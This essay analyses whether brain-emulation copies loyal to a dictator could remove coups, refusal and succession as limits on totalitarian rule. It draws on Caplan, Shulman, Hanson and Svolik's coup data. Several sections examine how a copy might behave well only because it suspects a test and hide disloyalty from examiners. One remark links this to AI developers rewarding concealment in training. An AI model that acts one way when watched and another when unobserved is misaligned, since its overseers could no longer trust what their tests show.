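# Loyal copies of minds and the internal limits on dictatorship

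## Brain emulation, totalitarian rule and the argument in outline

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would run a particular human mind as software. Because software is easy to copy, a dictator with access to emulations might staff his army, police and ministries with copies of a single person whose loyalty he had already checked. Dictators have always had to rule through other people, who may plot against them, ignore their orders or drop their policies after they die. If copies replaced these people, a dictatorship might last far longer than any has so far, perhaps forever. A small literature discusses this possibility. The economist Bryan Caplan and the researcher Carl Shulman supplied most parts of the argument between 2005 and 2010, and its main critic is another economist, Robin Hanson.

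### Emulations, saved states, copies and resets

The usual starting point is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The idea it describes is roughly to scan one person's brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it. If the model is faithful enough, it will act much as that person would.

They distinguished emulation from simulation. A system with state x(t) at time t, input I and output O follows the rules x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system simulates this one if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the original only if its states also change by the same rule f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Loosely, an emulation reproduces the process that generates the outputs as well as the outputs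 themselves. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

This difference would matter a good deal to a ruler. A mimic of a loyal officer might talk like him in ordinary times and still be no guide to what he would do during an attempted coup, because the record it learned from contains nothing like a coup.

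The strict definition is a little too strict for brains, which are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore settle for a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Two emulations of the same person might then do different things on the same morning, each of which the person might have done. Sandberg and Bostrom also suppose that a brain could be emulated without anyone understanding it as a whole, given a complete enough record of its parts and the local rules by which they change. If they are right, a state could copy a loyal person without knowing what makes her loyal.

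Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, set aside whether emulations would be conscious, because a model that functions enough like a human brain could do a person's work either way. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the work on mice and humans at the proof-of-concept stage, and the neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explained this September that nobody has uploaded a fly either.

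Suppose a government has emulated a police captain and stored a snapshot of her, called a saved state, at nine o'clock on a Monday. The government can use it to start one running emulation or ten thousand, each of which is called a copy. The copies are identical at first, with the same memories and the same opinion of the head of state, but they diverge as they work. One reads intercepted letters, another guards a prison, and by evening they all differ slightly. A change in a copy's values or loyalties is called drift. The government can deal with drift by a reset, which means ending the running copy and starting a fresh one from Monday's saved state. The fresh copy doesn't remember the letters or the prison, and it has none of the doubts they raised.

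Shulman first introduced this technique as a way to get more work done. An employer could save a worker at her most alert, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, then delete it afterwards and use the hardware for the next copy. He then applied the same method to motives. He used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who are all ready to be deleted in the service of the group's aims.

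### Authoritarian and totalitarian dictatorship

A dictatorship is any government in which one person or a small group holds power and the public has no regular means of removing them. Caplan distinguished two kinds in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). An authoritarian regime mainly wants to stay in power, while a totalitarian regime also wants to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into "willing servants of their rulers". By Caplan's count, the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians. He thinks only a small fraction of their brutality helped keep them in office, and the rest was aimed at remaking their subjects.

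Caplan borrows his list of such a regime's features from the historian Richard Pipes: an official ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. He derives all of these from the regime's one aim. People do not want to change their conduct radically, so the regime has to threaten them, and few will believe the threats unless it punishes a great many people. Rival ideas would distract people from the project, so the regime monopolises communications. Command of the economy removes other centres of power and makes every citizen depend on the state for a living.

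Caplan concedes that this description overstates these regimes' commitment to their ideology. Many members join the party for the perks, and over time the leadership tends to lose interest in changing human nature and concentrate on keeping control. So a country can move from totalitarian to authoritarian rule under the same party, which is how he reads China after Mao.

He adds in a footnote that authoritarian rule has been quite durable and is arguably still the most common form of government. Totalitarian rule has a much shorter record; Hitler's regime, for example, lasted less than thirteen years. Caplan attributes the difference to the effects of contact with the outside world. Many authoritarian governments give their citizens a tolerable life, so seeing richer and freer countries demoralises officials only mildly, and the regime can allow enough contact to keep up with its neighbours.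 If a totalitarian state stays open, its future leaders see how much better other people live and lose faith. If it shuts itself off, it stagnates, and eventually some neighbour can remove it at little risk.

The footnote gives no figures, and its use of "durable" is ambiguous, since a form of government can be common for centuries even if individual juntas and presidents-for-life don't last long. There is also little evidence on the totalitarian side of the comparison. Caplan treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one data point because the events were so closely connected. He still concludes that totalitarianism could have lasted much longer, and that it was short-lived more because of accident and avoidable mistakes than because of anything inherent in the system.

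Loyal copies would be useful to any dictator, but most useful to a totalitarian one. A totalitarian ruler needs officials, and eventually a successor, who will keep pursuing a project that makes most people miserable, even after they have seen the alternative. Such people are much harder to find than officials who simply obey, which is all an authoritarian ruler needs.

### Orwell's four causes of fall

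Caplan opens his discussion of stable totalitarianism with a passage from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. It comes from a forbidden book inside the story, which explains how the ruling Party keeps its hold. Orwell lists four ways in which a ruling group can lose power:

- a foreign enemy conquers it;
- it governs so badly that the masses revolt;
- it lets a strong and discontented middle group form beneath it;
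- it loses its self-confidence and its willingness to govern.

He writes that a ruling class able to guard against all four would stay in power permanently. He also says that the causes do not act alone and that all of them are usually present to some degree.

Conquest is the external cause. The others are internal and correspond fairly well to three dangers that recur in the literature on dictatorship. A discontented middle group is the natural source of a coup, in which insiders remove the ruler by force. A mass revolt is most dangerous when the soldiers and police sent against it hold back, so it belongs with refusal, in which people in the ruler's service fail to carry out orders, including by deserting or fleeing abroad. Loss of the will to govern can begin under a living ruler, but in Caplan's account it comes mainly through succession, when power passes to somebody who no longer believes.

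In the world of the novel, two of the dangers have faded. The three great powers cannot conquer one another, and the masses "never revolt merely because they are oppressed", since without a standard of comparison they don't notice their oppression. Orwell's narrator sees two remaining threats: able and underemployed people who want power for themselves, and the growth of "liberalism and scepticism" in the ruling group's own ranks. This theory comes from a work of fiction and isn't evidence, but it locates the weakness in the regime's staff, where Caplan and Shulman would later look for it. The remark about standards of comparison also makes the distinction between internal and external threats less clear, because a foreign country can bring a regime down without invading it, by being visibly better to live in.

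### The argument in five premises

Neither Caplan nor Shulman laid the argument out step by step. Put together from their work, it runs as follows.

1. Three things limit a totalitarian regime from inside: subordinates may overthrow the ruler, soldiers and officials may refuse his orders or flee, and his successor may abandon his policies.
2. All three limits exist because a ruler needs other people, who have wills of their own, differ from one another, and die.
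3. Brain emulation would supply any number of workers whose loyalty the ruler knows in advance and can preserve.
4. A ruler served by such workers would face none of the three limits.
5. If no outside rival remained either, his regime could last indefinitely.

The outcome would be stable worldwide totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that governs the whole world and has no foreseeable end. Loyalty here means a stable disposition to obey and protect a given person, office, cause or law, even when disobedience would be advantageous and nobody would notice. This is more demanding than obedience under observation, which dictators can already get.

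Premise 1 is a historical claim that can be tested against the record of real dictatorships, while premise 3 is a forecast about a technology that does not exist. Premise 2 connects them with an explanation that is easy to accept without scrutiny. If coups and refusals come only from differences of will among the people serving a ruler, then removing those differences removes the danger. But a perfectly loyal staff could still split if there are other causes, such as two commanders with the same values receiving different reports and drawing opposite conclusions.

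Premise 4 is incomplete because loyal workers do not stop a ruler from dying. To avoid succession altogether, he would have to live on, for instance as an emulation. Otherwise, the copies would have to be loyal to an office or a cause, so that they would install a successor who kept to his policies and remove one who did not. A saved state devoted to one man may be useless or even harmful after he dies.

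Premise 3 also involves machines, since an emulated soldier or policeman is software and would need them to act. The ruler would not have to replace his whole population, though, because the argument concerns only the people through whom he governs. His other subjects could remain human and discontented.

Premise 5 is conditional and does not explain how the rivals would disappear. It also claims only that the regime could last.

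### Where the parts came from

Caplan previewed his chapter's two warnings in a 2005 post on the economics site Econlib. The technological danger was anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the political danger was movement towards world government. In the chapter, he suggested that brain scans might expose secret sceptics before they rose in the party, and that better psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. Genetic testing could keep independent-minded citizens out of the party, or genetic engineering could stop them from being born. Life extension could keep the leader in place, so that he seldom had to be replaced. Caplan did not list emulation among these dangers. He expected rather little from better surveillance, because it catches ordinary dissidents, whom totalitarian states had never had much trouble suppressing.

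He would probably accept only part of premise 1. In his account, Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, so succession is nearly the only internal limit, and coups and refusal play almost no role. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that war, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought such states down. It also leaves out coups, so the evidence that they limit totalitarian rulers has to come from elsewhere.

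Caplan also gave numerical estimates, which he admitted involved guesswork. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for a thousand or more, at 5 per cent. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would change his estimate to 3 per cent if parents controlled it and 10 per cent under extensive government regulation. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall and 25 per cent if it falls to one, so for Caplan the absence of outside rivals matters much more than the technology. But the technology he considered here was genetic screening, which would at best improve the odds that a given official is reliable. He gave no estimate for anything as strong as copying the official.

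Shulman took that step while he was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was mainly interested in whether economic competition would favour superorganisms. One consequence he noted was that a government could copy one tested saved state billions of times to staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", and could replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work. There might be one such copy for every other resident. He wrote that a state might use this capacity, among other things, to ban weapons of mass destruction, enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", citing Caplan for the last.

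The members of Shulman's superorganisms serve shared aims and consent to their own deletion, whereas a dictator's staff would have to serve him. The argument about dictatorship therefore uses Shulman's method but makes the copies loyal to a ruler. This change matters because copies devoted to their own common purposes might have no use for a human ruler. Shulman cited an earlier debate involving Hanson for the fear that copies' values would change as their experiences diverged, and he offered resets as the solution. Hanson criticized the proposal in a reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*.

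## How a loyal copy would be chosen, tested and kept loyal

Shulman described in one paragraph how to produce emulations with trusted motives, so this account takes some details from his remarks on productivity and personal identity. A dictatorship using his procedure would, roughly, choose a person, scan her brain and save a state of the resulting emulation. It would run copies of that state through psychological tests and staged situations while examiners inspected the running software directly. It would then keep whichever state did best, start as many copies from it as it had posts to fill, and delete each copy after a short term of work.

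### What each step assumes

The choice of the original police captain matters because the later steps mostly sort and strengthen dispositions that she already has. Shulman expected the best candidates for emulation to combine productivity with suitable values and a suitable view of personal identity. The government has to find such a person and get hold of her brain only once, so it can search the whole country for a single fanatic. A state that recruits a million policemen in the ordinary way can't insist on exceptional devotion from all of them.

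Every copy starts from the same saved state of the captain, so whatever the examiners learn about that state applies to each copy at the moment it starts. The emulation must be faithful, because if the scan misses something that matters for loyalty, the captain's twenty years of good service are no evidence about her copies. She may also be more devoted on a good day than after a quarrel with her superior, so the government would save her state often and compare the saved versions.

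The examiners then test how the copy behaves. They might stage a scene in which a colonel takes her aside and invites her to join a plot. They assume that she would give a real plotter the same answer, which is doubtful if she suspects a test. They also inspect her software, hoping to find what her behaviour hides, but this works only if somebody can interpret the software.

Shulman suggested exposing thousands or millions of copies to different kinds of education, building the next generation from those that performed best, and deleting the rest. Experimenters could also alter the software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, although he expected most of these alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. He thought the educational experiments could make an emulation more willing to sacrifice itself. After many rounds, the saved state might be far more devoted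 than any living captain. But trainers who reward performance may end up with a copy that is very good at pleasing them but not loyal.

Mass-producing a tested copy works only if its loyalty carries over from the examination room to a border post or a prison. Deleting each copy after a short term limits how far its loyalty can drift, but this works only if the job can be done in that time and the copy accepts being deleted.

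### The ruler himself or a vetted servant

The ruler is an obvious candidate for copying, because he knows his own mind better than anyone else's and a copy of him would start with his opinions about the opposition and about which ministers to watch. In the book *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy run by emulations ("ems"), Hanson (2016) expected strong central rulers to become more feasible, partly because they could put short-lived copies in positions of high trust.

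The ruler's motives make him a difficult person to copy. Some of his aims stay the same whoever holds them. If he wants the revolution to survive, so does his copy, and the two can work together. But he presumably also wants to rule, and once he is copied, each of the two wants to be the one in charge and remembers having been in charge. Copying a devoted servant doesn't create this conflict, because if the captain wants the president to be safe, ten thousand copies of her all want the same man to be safe.

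Shulman considers an emulation who cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two of them. If she cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other, so she has reason to train them that way. This argument does not extend to a ruler who expects to go on living in his own body, because he wants his copies to care more about him than about themselves. Nothing in his character suggests that they would.

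The dictator may also lack the skills his copies would need. He is good at gaining and keeping power, which is a worrying skill in a subordinate, and he may be bad at accounting or running a prison. A government can instead copy people suited to each job, although each new original means another round of testing.

The ruler and the captain also want different things for themselves. A ruler used to living in a palace is unlikely to spend a day reading other people's letters and then accept deletion. The captain probably wants less, but she may have a daughter or hope for promotion, and every copy will start with the same attachments. The examiners would have to find a state in which these don't conflict with the work. A ruler could still use a few day-long copies of himself for the most secret reports and rely on servants for everything else.

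### Would the copies be docile?

Caplan and Hanson argued in 2016 about what sort of people would end up as emulations. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a review on the site Bet On It, Caplan expected owners to copy the most "robot-like" people rather than representative humans. By this he meant humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He predicted that emulations would be "heavily selected for docility" and would pose no serious threat to mankind.

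In a follow-up that July, Caplan described how owners might choose docile originals, run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to see what they could achieve, and then threaten every later copy with pain if it fell short. He saw little danger of organised rebellion, since the emulations would be bred for docility like farm animals. In *Robin's Turing Test*, also on Bet On It, he argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources on frightening them. But he conceded on Econlib (2016) that there is no standard academic theory of which people get emulated.

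In his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson allowed that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and more devoted to work than people today, but found the extreme version implausible. People have already varied a good deal in this respect. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human.

In another Overcoming Bias post, *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson then looked for evidence in research on slavery and personality. Personality researchers group docility with being submissive, dependent and pliant. It correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which lowers productivity, but also with agreeableness, which tends to raise it. Hanson concluded that neither employers nor slave buyers had put much emphasis on docility. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he responded to the psychiatrist and blogger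 Scott Alexander, who expected owners to drug and lobotomise emulations until they thought only about the task. Hanson argued that wandering minds notice hidden problems and that workers who take breaks get more done.

His evidence from slavery does not fully support his conclusion. He says he found no data on docility in slaves, but the price data he reports show that buyers in the American South paid more for a slave guaranteed not to run away, and a ruler would want something very similar. His argument from productivity is better, but it applies mainly to competing firms. A dictator might accept a less capable police force if it were safer, at least as long as no rival state was about to overtake him.

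But docility is a poor substitute for loyalty. A docile guard obeys whoever gives orders convincingly, including the colonel who has come to arrest the president. Docility might be enough to stop soldiers from refusing orders, but stopping a coup takes a guard who will refuse the colonel, and the meekest candidates are probably the worst at that. Caplan's reassurance also depends on who owns the copies. He had humans in general in mind as the owners, and in his earlier chapter on totalitarianism he had listed drugs that make people docile among the dangers.

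### Testing one mind many times

Security services have always been able to vet people by staging a bribe or a false conspiracy. They can do this only a few times with a living officer, because she remembers each attempt and becomes warier. The service can't return her to her earlier state and try a different approach.

A saved state removes this limit. The examiners could offer the same captain a bribe a thousand times, changing the sum, the person who offers it and the story he tells. Every copy would meet the offer for the first time, while the examiners would learn from each attempt. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of their own experience, so if she hesitated, the examiners could return to that moment and press harder. They could show her real state secrets, since they would delete the copy afterwards. They would have to vary the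 situation, because repeating a run with the same saved state, inputs and random noise would produce the same behavior and add no information.

Some invented numbers show how much repetition could achieve. Suppose that 10 per cent of candidates are disloyal, that each test exposes a disloyal candidate 30 per cent of the time, that the tests are independent, and that loyal candidates never fail. A disloyal candidate passes n tests with probability 0.7ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a candidate who has passed them all is disloyal is

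0.1 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7ⁿ).

With n = 20, 0.7ⁿ is about 0.0008, and the chance comes to about 1 in 11,000.

Suppose instead that half of the disloyal candidates never give themselves away. Out of 1,000 candidates, 900 are loyal, 50 are disloyal and careless, and 50 are disloyal and careful. Enough tests will remove the careless ones. That leaves 950 candidates, including the 50 careful disloyal ones, so a candidate who passes still has about a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal. More tests will not lower that chance.

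The two results are so far apart because of the independence assumption, which is a claim about the candidate's psychology. It suits someone who is tempted and sometimes slips, but not someone who has resolved to wait ten years for her chance, because she will wait in every run. A remaining risk of 1 in 11,000 would mean about one traitor among 11,000 separately vetted officers, but 11,000 copies of one officer would probably be all loyal or all disloyal.

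### When a copy cannot tell a test from real service

The examiners' best hope of exposing a careful traitor is to simulate the opportunity she has been waiting for. The simulation would have to be indistinguishable from reality for her to act. Hanson expected emulations to spend some of their time in such simulations. He predicted that they would suspect a simulation in any unusual situation, and that this suspicion would make them especially loyal just when it mattered.

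In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga worked out how an agent in this position should reason. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't. Dr. Evil can't use his memories to tell which one he is, because the duplicate has them too. Elga argued that he should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original, and that he should therefore surrender.

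If two people in the same world are in states that feel just the same, someone in that state should give equal credence to being either of them. The same general principle covers one person at different times. A man who wakes twice in the night, and has forgotten the first waking by the second, shouldn't be sure each time he wakes which waking it is. A copy started from Monday's saved state is in much the same position, since it can't tell its first run from its ten-thousandth.

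Elga's argument for the principle uses a coin. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. The person who wakes could be in any of four situations: heads and Al (HA), tails and Al (TA), heads and the duplicate (HD), or tails and the duplicate (TD). Elga makes three claims about what he should believe:

1. The probability of heads is 10 per cent.
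2. It is still 10 per cent on the assumption that he is Al, because the toss has no bearing on the duplication.
3. It is also 10 per cent on the assumption that he is in either HA or TD.

For the third claim, Elga imagines that the researchers let only Al wake after heads and only the duplicate wake after tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about how the coin fell, so he should remain 10 per cent confident that it landed heads. Claims 2 and 3 together give HA/(HA + TA) = HA/(HA + TD), so TA and TD are equally probable. Adding claim 1 makes HA and HD equally probable too. He should therefore assign equal probability to being Al and being the duplicate.

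Elga called the third claim the controversial one, and anyone who thinks Al should simply trust his memories will reject it. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objected that principles of this kind usually confuse risk with uncertainty, and that they lead to incoherence in some paradoxical cases. A ruler doesn't need this dispute to be settled, because a copy will be cautious if it gives any substantial weight to being in a test. But he has to predict how the captain will actually behave, and Elga's argument concerns only how she ought to reason.

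If the government stages 99 coups for every real one, a disloyal copy whom a colonel invites to join a plot should be 99 per cent sure that she is being tested. If she would gain G from a real coup and lose L by revealing her disloyalty in a staged one, joining makes sense only if 0.01 × G is greater than 0.99 × L, so the gain must be more than 99 times the loss. The ratio of staged to real cases has to be high in the particular situation the copy faces. If a million copies are on ordinary guard duty and only a thousand are in simulations of it, a copy on guard duty should conclude that her post is real. The ruler would therefore need to concentrate his tests on the rare moments when betrayal could hurt him.

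It is less clear what L would be for a copy who will be deleted that evening anyway. The Defense Force threatened torture, and a ruler could do the same. Giving herself away would also harm a copy devoted to some other cause, because the examiners would discard the saved state and her cause would lose its whole hidden army.

The suspicion that deters a traitor also makes her harder to find. If she thinks the colonel is probably an actor, she will report him just as a loyal copy would. In the invented example above, if her wariness cut the chance of exposure from 30 per cent per test to 3 per cent, twenty clean tests would still leave nearly a 6 per cent chance that she is disloyal, and it would take about 234 to get back to 1 in 11,000. Running that many tests is feasible with a saved state but hardly conceivable with a living officer. If wariness cuts the chance to zero, no number of tests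 will expose her. Loyal copies will also learn to behave as if someone is always watching, so the examiners will learn less from their good conduct.

A reset would erase what a copy learned during a test, but not what the original knew when the government scanned her. If she had lived in a state that constantly tests its servants, every copy would start out suspicious. The examiners want the copies they test to believe the situation is real, while the ruler wants the copies in service to suspect they are being tested. All the copies start with the same beliefs about how common tests are, though the government could tell the two groups different stories once they are running. If the examiners train copies by deleting every one they catch being disloyal and building the next generation from the rest, they reward concealment as well as loyalty. Developers of AI systems face the same problem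 in training.

Elga admitted to some discomfort about his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state as his own, and arranging for each to be tortured if it surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions, and the fate of the Earth would depend on a "brain race". A dictator could face something similar if a rival stole the saved state and ran simulations that punished copies for staying loyal.

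A copy who behaves well only because she thinks she might be in a test is cautious rather than loyal. The ruler may not mind as long as she remains unsure, but if something convinces her that the situation is real, the possibility of a test will no longer deter her.

### Reading motives from the software

Direct inspection could in principle get around this play-acting. The examiners would have a complete record of the captain's brain at every moment, which no interrogator has ever had. But if nobody understands how the brain works as a whole, the examiners might not know where in that record to find her motives.

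Hanson thinks that mind reading would be shallow. In *The Age of Em*, he suggests that one emulation could read another by reproducing the other's brain activity in the matching areas of its own brain. In his Overcoming Bias post *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, he accepts that whoever controls the computers could read the emulations running on them this way. He doubts that this would much help a government that can already hear everything its subjects say and control their news and schooling. Rebels could talk indirectly, in ways that shallow mind reading would miss, and lazy, corrupt or rebellious enforcers might help them.

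The ordinary signs of lying might be less useful in emulations. Hanson (1994) noted in *If Uploads Come First* that people often pick up unconscious signs of deception in a face, but that an emulation may have more conscious control over its face than a human does.

Hanson's doubt depends on an assumption he makes throughout his book, that people will still understand complex brains poorly when emulations arrive. That seems reasonable for the first years, but less so for a dictatorship meant to last for centuries, particularly because copies would be so useful for research. The examiners could persuade some copies of the captain to join a plot, leave others alone, and compare the activity of brains that had been identical an hour before. They might well learn to recognise when her particular brain was plotting.

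Such a detector would work best on the kinds of disloyalty that the examiners know how to produce. It would also need the disloyalty to be active during the examination. Suppose the captain would turn on the president if he ever harmed her daughter. She may never have thought about it, and her ordinary brain activity might not reveal it. The examiners could look for the disposition by staging the harm and watching what happens, but they would have to think of that scenario first, and they would be running another staged test instead of only inspecting her brain.

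### Why a copy would accept deletion

A government can switch off a copy without its consent, but a guard who knows she will soon be deleted, and minds, is dangerous to have near the president. Shulman pointed out that self-concerned emulations would prefer to escape. The threat of execution also won't deter a copy that is about to be deleted anyway.

The philosopher Derek Parfit offers one reason she might not mind. As Shulman presents his view, when we care about survival, psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter, not personal identity as such. Connectedness consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. In Parfit's teletransporter case, a machine destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. Shulman cites a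 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

A copy facing deletion would have to accept more than a person entering the teletransporter, whose successor remembers everything up to the moment of departure. The captain's copy has only a sibling, started from the same Monday morning, who will remember nothing of the day. Shulman distinguished "copy-descendants" from "copy-siblings" and said that the survey covered only descendants. Still, someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might think deletion is no worse than waking after a night of drinking with no memory of it. Hanson similarly expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember rather than a death. This is easier to believe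 of a copy that has worked for an hour than of one that has served for two years and made friends.

The other reason is devotion. Shulman wrote that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. The soldier could believe that each deletion is a real death and still accept it. Examiners can test this willingness fairly easily by running copies up to the moment of deletion and seeing how they behave in the last hour.

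In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) considered the ethics of rapidly replacing copies. They noted that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. If dying young is a serious loss to someone who could have lived much longer, rapid replacement would produce enormous numbers of such losses, and the minds involved would have an especially strong claim to resources for extending their lives. A dictator might ignore this argument, but his copies could reason the same way, and he would be relying on none of them being persuaded by it while working for him.

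Copies devoted to a cause could turn against the ruler. If a copy who gives up her life daily for the revolution decides that the ruler has betrayed it, fear of death won't hold her back. The ruler would be safer with copies devoted to him personally, but people who would die a hundred million times for one man may be much harder to find than people who would do it for a country or a faith.

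## Subordinates who overthrow the ruler

A dictator can't collect taxes, guard prisons and command an army on his own. He has to give these powers to other people, who can then use them to remove him. Such insiders removed most of the dictators who were forced from office between 1946 and 2008. Much of what dictators do to protect themselves from insiders makes their governments weaker or less competent. In theory, loyal copies would remove both the danger and the need for these precautions.

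### Why nobody can enforce a dictator's promises

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) describes two conflicts that a dictator faces, one with the population he rules and another with the allies who help him rule it. Svolik explains that dictators need allies because they rarely control enough resources to hold down a country alone. Bashar al-Asad, for example, had trained as an eye doctor before he became president of Syria in 2000, and he could take over because his father had assembled a coalition of old comrades-in-arms, businessmen and party officials to support him.

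Such allies expect something in return, perhaps control of a ministry or a say in policy. In a democracy they could take a broken agreement to court. A dictatorship has no independent authority that could make the ruler keep his word, and either side may resort to violence. The ruler is always tempted to take a little more than they agreed, for instance by giving a friend command of the police. According to Svolik, only the allies' threat to replace him can deter him. Svolik calls an attempt to replace him an "allies' rebellion", and most coups are of this kind.

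Formal institutions help to some extent. If a ruling committee meets regularly under known rules, its members will notice when the ruler breaks them, and they are less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding. But somebody still has to punish him, and *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2009) concludes that power-sharing through institutions works only when a credible threat of rebellion backs it. China's rules of collective leadership held under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, when two coalitions were evenly balanced and the leader was only the first among equals. The same kind of rules did not restrain Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, who had far larger followings than any of their colleagues.

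This slightly complicates premise 2 of the argument, which traces the danger to differences of will. An ally may be willing to keep his side of the bargain and still rebel because he expects the ruler to break it. Vetting him for good character would not solve this problem. The ruler needs servants who will stay loyal even if he cheats them, and the police captain's copies are supposed to be like that. They want him to be safe, so he does not need to promise them anything. They would also have no reason to threaten him, so the one restraint Svolik finds on a dictator's ambitions would be gone.

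### How dictators have lost power

Svolik collected data on every authoritarian leader who held office for at least one day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by non-constitutional means. He left out leaders who died naturally or who departed through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. This left 316 leaders, and he could clearly establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
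|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin killed him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign intervention removed him | 16 | 5% |

Insiders also account for the most removals if one drops the leaders who lasted less than a year, who may simply have been inexperienced.

Svolik counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. He includes the 1964 removal of Nikita Khrushchev by party colleagues, who replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work*, use the term only when members of the regime's own military overthrow the leader, which is closer to everyday usage. The difference is large. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two thirds of all leadership changes in Svolik's data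 broke official rules or established conventions, but only about a third involved overt violence.

Loyal guards can protect a ruler even from his colleagues on the ruling committee, because the committee can remove him only if his guards obey it. If all the guards are copies of a loyal captain, a vote to remove the ruler will have no effect. A few hundred copies in the right posts might therefore prevent many coups, long before the ruler had enough copies to staff a whole state.

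The figures cover only the 303 leaders who fell, so they show how dictators are forced out, not how likely any given dictator is to be forced out. Stalin and Mao, who died in office, are not included. Removing a ruler also does not always end his regime. Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, found that coups triggered 102 of the 201 breakdowns of autocracies between 1950 and 2004, or about half.

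### Rival armies and too few trusted men

A dictator can't make his allies trust him, so he usually tries to make a coup difficult instead. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. They gave the most sensitive posts to people with family, tribal or religious ties to the ruler. They built a second army alongside the regular one, and several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They spent heavily on these measures. They also trained their regular officers well. Quinlivan argues that this makes a coup harder because a skilled officer knows how much force it would need. He will want more units and a detailed plan, so he has to recruit more conspirators and send more messages, which gives the security services a better chance of catching him.

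The methods seem to have worked. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power, and he was still president when Quinlivan wrote almost thirty years later. But *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, an article covering the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that although coups became rarer, a ruler's risk of being overthrown at some point in his longer time in office remained high. On this reading, coup-proofing delayed coups without making officers any less inclined to overthrow the ruler.

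These rulers were always short of people they could trust. Quinlivan calculated how many men Asad could have drawn from the group he relied on in Syria, his fellow Alawites, a religious minority of about 12 per cent. Men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 per cent of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them per 1,000 residents. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 residents, but keeping order by force during the conflict in Northern Ireland took as many as 20. Saddam Hussein's own tribe was about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population. The same method, with Iraq's age distribution, gives about one man from the tribe for every 7,000 residents.

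A ruler can run out of men he trusts, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq. His Republican Guard, which existed to stop coups, was a single brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980. After 1987 it grew to twenty-eight brigades, far too many to fill from his home town, so the regime recruited from other communities and screened the men in other ways. After the Gulf War of 1991, the regime formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect itself from the ordinary Republican Guard.

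Even family could be a threat. Asad had put his brother Rifaat in command of the Defense Companies, which guarded the capital. When Asad fell ill in 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him, and he brought other units into Damascus. The two sides confronted each other for weeks in early 1984, until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down. Iraq's rulers had learned the risk of having only one security chief in 1973, when theirs nearly succeeded in a coup.

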